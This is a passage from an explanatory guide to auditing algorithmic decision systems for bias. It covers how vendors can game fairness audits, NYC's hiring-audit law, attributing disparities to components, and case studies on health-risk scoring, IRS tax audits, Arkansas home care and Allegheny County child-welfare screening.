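| The vendor gives auditors different answers from the public | Flag rates in the audit differ from the deployer's own | Include cases whose real results the auditor already knows |
| The vendor chooses the sample | Group sizes or overall rates do not match the deployer's totals | Draw the sample from the full list |
| The vendor limits the questions | The report leaves out some groups, jobs or stages | Compare its scope with the decision people complain about |
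| The vendor pays the auditor | The contract lets the vendor veto or edit the findings | Read the contract, and have someone else repeat the analysis |
| Someone adjusts the outputs until a summary figure looks equal | One measure is almost equal while others are worse than before | Compare error rates before and after the adjustment |
| The vendor changes the system after the audit | The version number or the flag rate changes | Repeat the measurement on recent decisions |

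A misleading sample can look like the result of routine data cleaning. In the invented example, the benefits software flagged 30% of people who had moved in the past year and 5% of everyone else. If the vendor supplied only records "with a stable address history", the auditor would find that the software flagged 5% of each group. She could detect the problem by comparing that rate with the office's own figures, which show that the software flags 12% of all recipients. But a more careful vendor could pick records that match the 12% and still hide the gap between groups, so the auditor should draw the sample herself.

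Vendors can mislead auditors without giving a false answer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching adverts. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' results then looked better than the site as a whole, because Meta had not started to screen adverts systematically.

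### How few answers a vendor has to change

Godinot and colleagues treat an audit as a game. The auditor submits cases and fails the system if the gap between two groups' rates exceeds a permitted level. The vendor knows which cases belong to the audit and may change any answer. To pass, it needs to change at least this many:

answers to change = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the sample

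Suppose the clinic tests 200 minority and 200 majority recipients and permits a gap of 5 percentage points. The software flags 40 of the minority (20%) and 20 of the majority (10%). The vendor can pass by removing ten of the minority's flags (0.05 × 200), which lowers the minority rate to 15%. If the sample instead mirrored the office's population, with 80 minority and 320 majority recipients, removing four would be enough. An auditor should therefore include similar numbers from each group.

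The auditor can catch some of these changes with canaries, cases whose real result she already knows. The clinic has some in its files, because its clients can find out whether the software flagged them. The chance of catching the vendor is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here m is the number of changed answers, n the number of cases, k the number of canaries, and q the chance that the vendor fails to recognise a canary. With ten changed answers among 400 cases and q = 0.8, 20 canaries would expose the vendor 33% of the time and 50 canaries 64% of the time.

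The clinic can do better by choosing canaries whose results the vendor is likely to change. If the vendor removes ten of the 40 minority flags, ten canaries drawn from those 40 people would expose it 89% of the time. A vendor that expected this could flag ten more majority recipients instead, so the clinic would also need canaries from the majority recipients whom the software had not flagged.

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) cites earlier work in which an auditor's prior knowledge limited manipulation under certain conditions, but only if the vendor did not have the same knowledge. It also cites a proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no way of choosing queries beats picking them at random.

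### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that stops the vendor from learning which answers count:

1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a long list of cases.
2. The vendor runs every case through its system and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a code that would expose any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and retrieves their answers by private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the vendor which entries she reads.
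4. The auditor compares the groups and checks the canaries.

The vendor can still falsify answers, but it has to do so across the whole list. It also has to overcorrect, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full list does. The exchange took little computing time, about 0.12 seconds with a one-gibibyte database.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained a model on the COMPAS data and calculated how many answers a vendor would have to change to hide half of the model's 16.4-point racial gap. A vendor that knew the audit cases would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers, compared with 156 of 2,778 under the protocol. The protocol raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries, and from 11% to 21% with five. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases and the gap was under one point, the chance of detection was less than 3%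 even with 50 canaries.

The COMPAS improvement is probably overstated. Changing 156 answers would remove the entire gap from the long list, and the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes to pass, not the minimum. By a rough standard calculation, about 95 changes would give the vendor the 80% chance of passing assumed in the experiment, with about a 75% chance of detection. Hiding the questions therefore helps, but good canaries and balanced groups probably help more.

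### Changing the system after it passes

Even a perfectly honest audit covers only the cases in it. Verma and colleagues calculate how much disparity a company could add afterwards while giving the same answers on every audited case:

added gap ≥ (N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

B is the number of audited cases, and N is the number of people whose result the company could change to widen the gap. At the benefits office, the vendor could flag the 1,600 unflagged minority recipients and clear the 800 flagged majority recipients, so N is 2,400. After an audit of 1,000 cases, the vendor could add at least (2,400 − 1,000) ÷ 8,000, or 17.5 percentage points, to the gap.

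The formula is exact only when the groups are the same size. Here the auditor's best choice is to check 1,000 of the unflagged minority recipients, since each affects the gap four times as much as a majority recipient. The vendor could still flag the other 600 and clear all 800 flagged majority recipients. Half of the minority and none of the majority would then be flagged, which would widen the gap by 40 points, from 10 to 50.

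An auditor who concentrates on the most exposed cases estimates the current gap poorly. To estimate it accurately as well, she has to spread her cases more evenly, which leaves the vendor more room.

These worst cases assume that the company can set each person's result separately and wants the widest gap possible. When Verma and colleagues tried this with ordinary models on three datasets, the added gaps were smaller than the theoretical maximum, and they shrank as the audits grew. The practical remedy is to measure the system again from real decisions, which the vendor cannot tailor to a list of test cases.

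### Pooling several auditors

A single auditor, such as a clinic, may have too few cases for a reliable result, but several auditors could combine theirs. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) have each auditor share only four counts: the number of cases it submitted from each of the two groups, and the number in each group that got a positive answer. The auditors should add up these counts instead of averaging their separate gaps in positive rates, because the gap is very unreliable for an auditor with 300 cases from one group and five from the other.

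When auditors pool their results, dishonest ones can make an unfair system look fair. In one experiment, 20 honest auditors tested whether a language model marked comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at different rates. The true gap was 23 points, but adding two auditors who invented their counts moved the estimate into the range that counted as fair.

The proposed defence against dishonest auditors splits the audit into many rounds, each with a fixed number of queries. Every auditor gives less weight to colleagues whose new counts do not fit their earlier ones, because a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting their counts to cancel out the honest ones. In the experiments, very or moderately unfair models never passed, even when 49% of auditors were dishonest. Models close to the fairness limit were the hardest to judge, because a small error could reverse the verdict.

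Real vendors may break the assumptions behind all of this work. Biswas and colleagues assume that the vendor answers auditors as it answers everyone else, which Godinot and colleagues doubt, and that dishonest auditors do not coordinate. But a vendor could pay two consultancies and give both the same instructions. The protocol for hiding questions works only if the vendor agrees to run it or a regulator can force it to, and the long list must resemble the people the system judges. All three papers mainly analyse yes-or-no outputs and differences in rates between two groups. None of their protections would detect a deployer that lowers the cut-off or caseworkers who favour one group.

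### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an annual independent bias audit for certain automated hiring tools. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use such a tool. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first attempt at an auditing regime for commercial machine-learning systems.

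The audits report impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined, but do not have to cover age or disability. The ratio compares selection rates if a tool selects applicants. If the tool gives scores, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

The median can be a poor substitute for an employer's real cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

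For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of the data had little to do with real hiring. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' records, but the law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer may post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

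Even more of the audits, 83%, lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants listed as Black, or 45%, and the group with the highest rate was selected 50% of the time. The ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants gave no race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the rate would fall to 90 ÷ 250, or 36%, and the ratio to 0.72. When Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same racial and sex mix as the others.

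Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tool. Outsiders cannot easily check those decisions.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city agency struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The comptroller found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, according to *NY State Audits Local Law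 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law. The city had found only one problem and received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Complaints are a weak way to enforce this law, since applicants often don't know that a tool screened them.

The law is defensible as a first step. The civil-liberties group NYCLU (2023) told the city that the law "laudably attempts to tackle bias". Without it, Gerchick and colleagues would have had far fewer audits to criticise, and other legislators could build on their recommendations, such as a central archive and version numbers for each tool. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that fines can reach $1,500 a day for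 repeated violations. For now, a published audit is a useful lead for an investigator but weak evidence that a particular employer's tool is fair.

### The audit that pymetrics paid for

In summer 2020, researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics' hiring software with the company's money and cooperation. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes how the team protected its independence. The company paid in advance, so the money did not depend on the result. It did not know the researchers' methods or questions beforehand, and it could not stop them from publishing, though they had to keep its code and data confidential. The researchers also released the contract and the budget.

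The auditors mainly checked whether pymetrics' source code tested each model against the four-fifths rule, as the company said. They confirmed that it did for five racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They also tried to trick the system into approving a biased model by feeding it manipulated data, but failed. They did not examine whether the games measure ability, or whether the models were fair to other groups, such as disabled people. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a later paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has eight authors, including four pymetrics employees.

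The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed, and nothing suggests they were wrong about the code. But the code tested each model on people chosen in advance, so passing could not rule out the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues later found among real applicants.

The report also repeats some figures from the company without checking them. Pymetrics told the auditors that over 75% of players filled in its demographic survey, which came after the games, but most applicants in the later records had no recorded race. Readers should separate what an auditor checked from what the vendor told her. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the later study, advises employers to write contracts that require selection rates for each position, according to HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

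### Corrections applied only to outputs

A college that cannot change a vendor's model can still adjust the model's predictions until a fairness figure improves. McConvey and colleagues tried six such corrections at the Ontario college, using 42,138 of the 168,550 records for the final comparison. The model could fail a group by flagging students who would have completed their programme, or by missing students who were struggling.

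| Correction | Figure it was meant to equalise | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|
| Switch selected predictions for women and men | Share of successful students whom the model recognised: gap fell from 3.5 points to 0.3 | The model missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41% |
| Set separate cut-offs for domestic and international students | Share predicted to succeed: gap fell from 16 points to 3 | The model flagged over half of each group, including half of the international students who succeeded |
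| Change predictions in favour of the smaller group | Share predicted to succeed: gap between domestic and international students rose from 16 points to 20 | The model missed 77% of struggling international students, up from 56% |

A dashboard showing only the middle column would make the first two corrections look like successes. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" and stress that it can happen without anyone intending it. The second correction would also overwhelm the staff. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

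The third correction and one other used group size to decide that international students were disadvantaged, although the model already predicted success for a larger share of them than of domestic students. When the researchers redirected the other correction towards domestic students, the gap fell to 8.6 points, but the model missed 50% of struggling domestic students instead of 44%. Other corrections did very little, including one that changed at most 23 predictions.

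The researchers could not check their model's predictions against those of the college's real system, and they had no data on race or disability. They also simulated the contract's limits at only one college, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. However, any vendor that reports a single equalised figure could be hiding the same kind of trade-off.

### A checklist for reading an audit report

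1. Find out who paid the auditor, and whether the payer could delay, edit or block the report.
2. Check the version of the system and the dates of the data. If the vendor has since updated the system, the result may be out of date.
3. Identify the decision that the auditor measured. Equal scores do not guarantee equal flags, investigations or job offers.
4. Compare the cut-off in the audit with the one that the deployer uses.
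5. Find out where the cases came from and who chose them. Give little weight to random or synthetic data, and ask how many of the cases came from this deployer.
6. Compare the overall rates with the deployer's own totals.
7. Look for counts, not only ratios, for each group and each job. Recalculate one or two of the ratios.
8. Count the people whose group is unknown, and work out how far they could move the result.
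9. See whether the auditor checked any answers against real decisions, and which facts she took from the vendor.
10. If anyone adjusted the outputs, ask for both kinds of error in each group before and after.
11. List the groups and harms that the audit left out, then reread the conclusion. An audit of race and sex in one product cannot support a claim that the product is "free of bias".

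## Tracing a disparity to a component

Suppose the benefits office accepts the legal-aid clinic's finding that it stops minority recipients' payments three times as often as majority recipients', and asks what it should change. To answer, the clinic has to attribute the disparity, or a share of it, to a component. That means working out how much of the gap would disappear if that component were different and the others stayed the same.

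How much of a disparity a component causes depends on the alternative it is compared with. Raising the threshold slightly and switching the software off would have very different effects, so a claim that "the threshold causes half the gap" is incomplete until the auditor specifies the alternative threshold.

### Finding the stage where the gap widens

The clinic can start with the counts it already has. For each stage, it calculates what share of the people who reached that stage went on to the next one.

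| Stage | Minority | Majority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all recipients | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 2.0 |
| Investigated, out of those flagged | 240 of 400 (60%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Payments stopped, out of those investigated | 120 of 240 (50%) | 160 of 320 (50%) | 1.0 |

The ratios multiply to give an overall disparity of 3.0 (2.0 × 1.5 × 1.0). The flags double the minority's relative risk, the choice of whom to investigate raises it by another 50%, and the final decision leaves it unchanged. The clinic can calculate this without the vendor's help.

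A gap measured in percentage points is harder to divide between the software and the caseworkers. If the software flagged 10% of each group, the office would stop payments for 3% of the minority instead of 6%, and the gap with the majority would fall from 4 points to 1. If caseworkers instead investigated 40% of each group's flagged cases, the gap would fall from 4 points to 2. These reductions add up to 5 points, more than the whole gap, because some people would be protected by either change alone.

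The stage where a gap widens may not contain the component responsible. Suppose caseworkers see each flagged person's score and investigate 70% of the high scorers and 30% of the rest, whatever their group. If 300 of the 400 flagged minority recipients have high scores, but only 200 of the 800 flagged majority recipients do, the caseworkers will investigate 240 minority recipients (60%) and 320 majority recipients (40%). The ratio of 1.5 between those rates would come from the scores, so training the caseworkers to avoid bias would not reduce it. The clinic can check for this by comparing the investigation rates of flagged minority and majority recipients with similar scores.

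The ratio of 1.0 at the last stage is also ambiguous. The office investigated a larger share of the flagged minority recipients, so it may have reached weaker cases. If it did and still stopped payments in half the cases, it may have judged minority recipients more strictly, or more of those recipients may have been claiming wrongly. The clinic would have to read a sample of case files to find out.

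### Changing two components at once

The flags contribute most to the disparity, so the clinic looks at them next. In the earlier example, the software flagged 30% of people who had moved in the past year and 5% of everyone else, and the records listed 1,200 minority recipients as having moved. Suppose the office discovers that 480 of those moves were temporary stays that staff had entered as new addresses. The vendor agrees to rescore everyone with corrected records. It also tries a higher threshold, at which the software flags 15% of people who moved and 2.5% of everyone else.

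| Address records | Threshold | Minority flagged | Majority flagged | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Current | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Corrected | Current | 14% | 10% | 4 points | 1.4 |
| Uncorrected | Higher | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| Corrected | Higher | 7% | 5% | 2 points | 1.4 |

Correcting the data removes 6 points if the vendor does it first (from 10 to 4), but only 3 if the vendor has already raised the threshold (from 5 to 2). Raising the threshold removes 5 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. The order matters because a false record of a move adds less to the disparity when moving is less likely to trigger a flag.

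The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It averages a component's effect over every possible order:

- data: (6 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4.5 points
- threshold: (5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points

These add up to the 8 points that the two changes remove together. The other 2 points arise because minority recipients actually move more often.

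The Shapley value is attractive because the shares always add up to the total reduction in the gap, a component that never affects the gap gets nothing, and two components with identical effects get equal shares. But the split is a convention, not a fact about the software, and none of the vendor's runs removed 4.5 points. An office that can make only one change should compare the 6 points removed by correcting the data alone with the 5 removed by raising the threshold alone. An office that has already decided to raise the threshold should expect correcting the data to remove 3 more points.

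The shares also depend on how the auditor measures the disparity. Raising the threshold halves both groups' flag rates, so it halves the gap in percentage points but leaves the ratio at 2.0. The threshold accounts for 44% of the improvement when the disparity is measured in points and none when it is measured as a ratio. The clinic should publish all four rows of the table and treat the Shapley shares as a summary of them.

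### What only the vendor can provide

An outsider cannot produce this table. The vendor has to keep the version of the software that made the original decisions, let someone submit thousands of corrected records to it, and return the results without affecting anyone's payments. Testing a different target variable takes more work, because the vendor has to train a new model. The number of runs doubles with each added component, so two components need four runs and five need 32.

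| Component | Change to test | Who can usually run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct the records and score everyone again | The vendor |
| Target variable | Train the model to predict something else | The vendor, or approximately a researcher with similar training data |
| Threshold | Apply a different cut-off to the same scores | The deployer, if it kept the scores |
| Interface | Hide the score from staff for a random half of cases | The deployer, if the software lets it |
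| Staff | Compare decisions on cases with the same score | The deployer |
| Policy | Change what happens to people after a flag | The deployer |

A deployer should ask for these functions before it signs the contract. Even then, the components of some products, such as remote exam proctoring software, are hard to separate.

### Dividing a gap among a model's inputs

Researchers more often use Shapley values for the narrower task of dividing a disparity among a model's inputs. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) calculates a value for each group, splits it into contributions from the inputs, and treats the difference between the groups' contributions from each input as that input's share of the disparity. The clinic could use this method to calculate how much of the gap in flags to assign to address changes, but it would leave out the caseworkers and the office's policies.

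*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) cautions that dividing a disparity among inputs ignores possible causal links between them. If the software counted both address changes and returned letters, the method might assign half the gap to each. But letters often come back because someone has moved, so after correcting the false moves, the office might still have some wrong addresses and returned letters that it could fix. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) therefore divides the disparity among causal paths, such as the path from group membership through moving house and returned letters to a flag. The auditor has to know or assume how the inputs affect one another, and a wrong assumption will produce wrong shares.

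The choice of measure also depends on whether the auditor can change the inputs or only observe them, and *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes different measures for the two cases. If she can do neither and has to use a surrogate model, the shares of the disparity she calculates describe the surrogate rather than the original system.

Auditors seldom get a vendor to run a full set of tests. In the following cases, researchers and lawyers isolated a component by other means.

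### The target variable: health costs in place of health needs

US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product using records from a large academic hospital. They had risk scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients, along with the patients' later costs and illnesses. The hospital automatically offered the extra help to patients whose scores were in the top 3%.

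The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to qualify.

One rival explanation was that the model predicted costs badly for Black patients. To test this, the researchers compared scores with later costs and found that Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs. The model was therefore predicting costs, as its developers had trained it to do. But because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients, so cost is a poor proxy for need.

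The researchers then tested the target variable directly by training models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of those scoring in the top 3% when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The study is better known for its estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. It measures the size of the disparity, but changing the target variable alone would probably not produce so large an increase. The comparison of 14.1% with 26.7% is better evidence of what a new target would do.

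The researchers had the scores, the inputs and the later outcomes, knew the target, and could train their own models without the vendor's code. Few outside auditors have had this much access. The researchers contacted the vendor, which confirmed the problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. Together they then tried a target that combined health with costs, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. They planned to use the results in a later version of the product. The 84% reduction was measured in a test, so it does not show that patients have since received more help.

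### The selection objective: US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, and its automated selection of returns for audit does not use it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014, and estimated race from names and addresses.

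The researchers first looked for the part of the system where the gap arose. Audits by post accounted for nearly all of it. The gap was also much larger among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low to moderate incomes. The IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants.

The study's preferred calculation attributes 70% to 73% of the gap to racial differences in audit rates among people who claimed the credit. It attributes another 20% to 21% to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often, because the IRS audits claimants of every race more often than other people.

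These shares illustrate the order problem in real data. By the study's lower estimate, the audit rates of Black and other claimants differed by 1.95 percentage points. About 32% of Black taxpayers claimed the credit, compared with 17% of others. Multiplying 1.95 by the Black claim rate gives 0.63 points, or 78% of the overall gap of 0.81. Multiplying it by the other taxpayers' rate gives 0.34 points, or 41%. Across all the calculations in the study's appendix, the share ranged from 32% to 83%. A reader who sees only one figure, like the 78% in GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, would not know how much it depends on the method. But in every calculation, unequal audit rates among claimants contributed substantially to the gap.

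#### Simulating a different objective

The researchers next tried to explain why the IRS audited Black claimants more. Ordinary audits cover only the returns the agency chose to examine, but the IRS also audits a random sample in detail for research. The study used nearly 72,000 of these random audits and treated the EITC claimants among them as a small population whose errors were known. The researchers could then rank these claimants' returns in different ways, select the top 1.45% of each ranking (the share of claimants the IRS actually audited), and see who was selected.

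| Basis for selecting EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's real selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | 1.96 points |
| Predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 1.75 points |
| True overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | 1.08 points |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 points |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 points |

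The simulated system selected Black claimants more often when its objective was to find overclaimed credits, but less often when it was to find all underreported tax. The objective matters because Black claimants were more likely to claim a child who did not qualify, an error that produces large overclaims of credits. But the largest amounts of underreported tax came mainly from business income, and the people responsible were disproportionately not Black.

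The table also shows the effect of prediction accuracy separately from that of the objective. With credits as the objective, replacing predictions with perfect knowledge would cut the gap from 1.75 to 1.08 points, so uneven errors add to the disparity. One likely reason for the uneven errors is missing data. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and the father's details were missing for 53.6% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 36.9% on others'. But with total underreported tax as the objective, perfect knowledge would raise Black claimants' audit rate from 0.45% to 0.74%, so the effect of better predictions on Black taxpayers depends on what the system predicts.

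The researchers tested several rival explanations:

- **Disparate treatment.** This is very unlikely among EITC claimants, because automated processes that do not use race select most of their returns.
- **More underreporting by Black claimants.** The IRS audited Black claimants more often even when the researchers compared people who had underreported similar amounts.
- **A few glaring signs of error.** The researchers tested the most important inputs one at a time and found none that both predicted errors unusually well and produced an unusually large disparity.

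The researchers ran the simulations with their own models, trained on much the same information as the IRS has, rather than with the agency's confidential software. With the credit objective, these models produced a gap close to the real one, which makes the explanation convincing but does not prove it. The study provides less evidence about people who did not claim the credit. IRS staff may choose some of those audits, so the researchers could not rule out disparate treatment in that group.

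#### Access and later changes

This study would have been impossible without the government's cooperation. According to Stanford HAI (2023), the team gained access after President Biden signed an executive order on his first day in office that required federal agencies to assess racial equity in their programmes. Treasury economists then worked with the Stanford team, and two of the study's eight authors worked at the IRS and the Treasury. The IRS showed team members how it selected returns for audit, but did not let them publish which details most affected a person's chance of being audited.

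The IRS publicly acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), it began changing how its risk scores use information about where children live. It also reduced EITC audits, introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots, one focused on business expenses. But *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the agency had not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The agency planned to analyse the results by race only after the audits had finished.

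GAO also found a problem in how the IRS judges its audit selections. The agency counts an audit as successful if it changes the tax owed, even when the tax changed only because the taxpayer never replied. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. If the agency uses these results to plan future audits, it may select more people who do not answer letters, whether or not they owe anything. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open after the agency's January 2025 updates.

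Changing the objective also costs money. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. In the simulation, switching objectives raised the share of selected returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS needs experienced auditors to do this work. It lost thousands of auditors and other staff in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

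### The software itself: home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people at home in Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and decided how many hours of care to award. The state then switched to an algorithm that used about 60 facts from an assessment to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. The algorithm cut the weekly hours of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 to 32, although her condition had not improved, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

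Dobbs was one of many people who lost hours. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* quotes Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas as saying that about half of the people in the programme did. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, puts typical cuts for people with severe disabilities at 20% to 50%. State officials replied that many people had gained hours, but recipients argued that the state could not produce data on gains or losses.

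Legal Aid of Arkansas had to file lawsuits before its lawyers could question the people responsible and compare the software with the method it was supposed to follow. They learned of two errors. The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes. A separate coding error affected people with cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong result, usually too few hours. The AI Incident Database also notes reports that small changes in a person's answers could greatly change the result.

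Officials had defended the algorithm as a remedy for bias among nurses. But nurses awarding too many hours can't fully explain the cuts to people affected by the coding errors, because the software failed to count a condition that its own rules said should count. Nurse bias could still explain the other cuts, though recipients pointed out that the state had no evidence of it.

The errors also do not account for all the cuts. Officials had decided how many hours each category would get, so a person with neither condition could lose hours even if the software worked as intended. Correcting the code would show how much the errors contributed, and changing the hours for each category would show how much the policy contributed. Nobody seems to have published either calculation.

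The case also did not establish disparate impact in the usual sense. Everyone in the programme was elderly or disabled, so the comparison would have to be between people with different disabilities. People with cerebral palsy probably fared worse than others with similar needs because of the errors, but we cannot tell by how much without records for the whole programme.

In May 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm, which then covered about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). The judge ruled that the state had not given the public proper notice. The ruling did not depend on the errors, and the state could use the algorithm again if it adopted the rules correctly.

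Arkansas later replaced the algorithm with another assessment, but the cuts continued. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*, the new assessment cut care for Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, from 33 to 24 hours a week. This suggests another component contributed, and De Liban thinks it was the state's wish to save money. The state settled a lawsuit over improper cuts for $460,000 and promised changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). Lawyers in Nebraska have since sued over a similar system for people with developmental disabilities, as the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* describes.

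### The staff: child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the tool recommends an investigation by default, though supervisors can overrule it.

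Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would happen if the tool made the decisions alone. They used the scores and the staff's real decisions to simulate a policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They also observed and interviewed 13 staff members.

The county sent the researchers corrected data after they had published their results. The table uses the new figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

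| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Removing the staff would have raised the gap by 10.8 points. In interviews, staff said they considered everything they knew about a family and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

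The tool alone had a larger gap than the staff at every cut-off from 10 to 20, so this result does not depend on the researchers' choice of 15. That choice did produce the second-largest gap in the range. Some of the staff's disagreements with the tool went against Black families or in favour of white ones. In the original data, staff investigated 15.9% of all the Black children despite a score below the cut-off, and declined to investigate 17.6% of all the white children despite a score above it.

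The corrected data overturned one of the original findings. The tool alone had seemed more accurate than staff who used it (51.0% versus 46.5%), but with the corrected data it was less accurate (48.4% versus 50.4%). The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Much of the change came from counting rules, such as how to identify the same child in different reports, so an auditor should agree on these rules with the deployer before calculating anything.

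#### Comparing the tool with what came before

The county never intended the tool to decide alone. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, criticise the comparison as purely theoretical and examine what happened when the county gave the tool to its staff. Using reports from 2010 to 2020, they found that before the county introduced the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in how often children were taken from their homes within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

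A general trend is an unlikely explanation for the narrowing gap. The researchers checked that investigation rates for Black and white children had followed similar trends before August 2016. For removals, they also used a comparison group of reports that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. If something else had caused the change, it should have affected those reports too. The result using this comparison group was similar.

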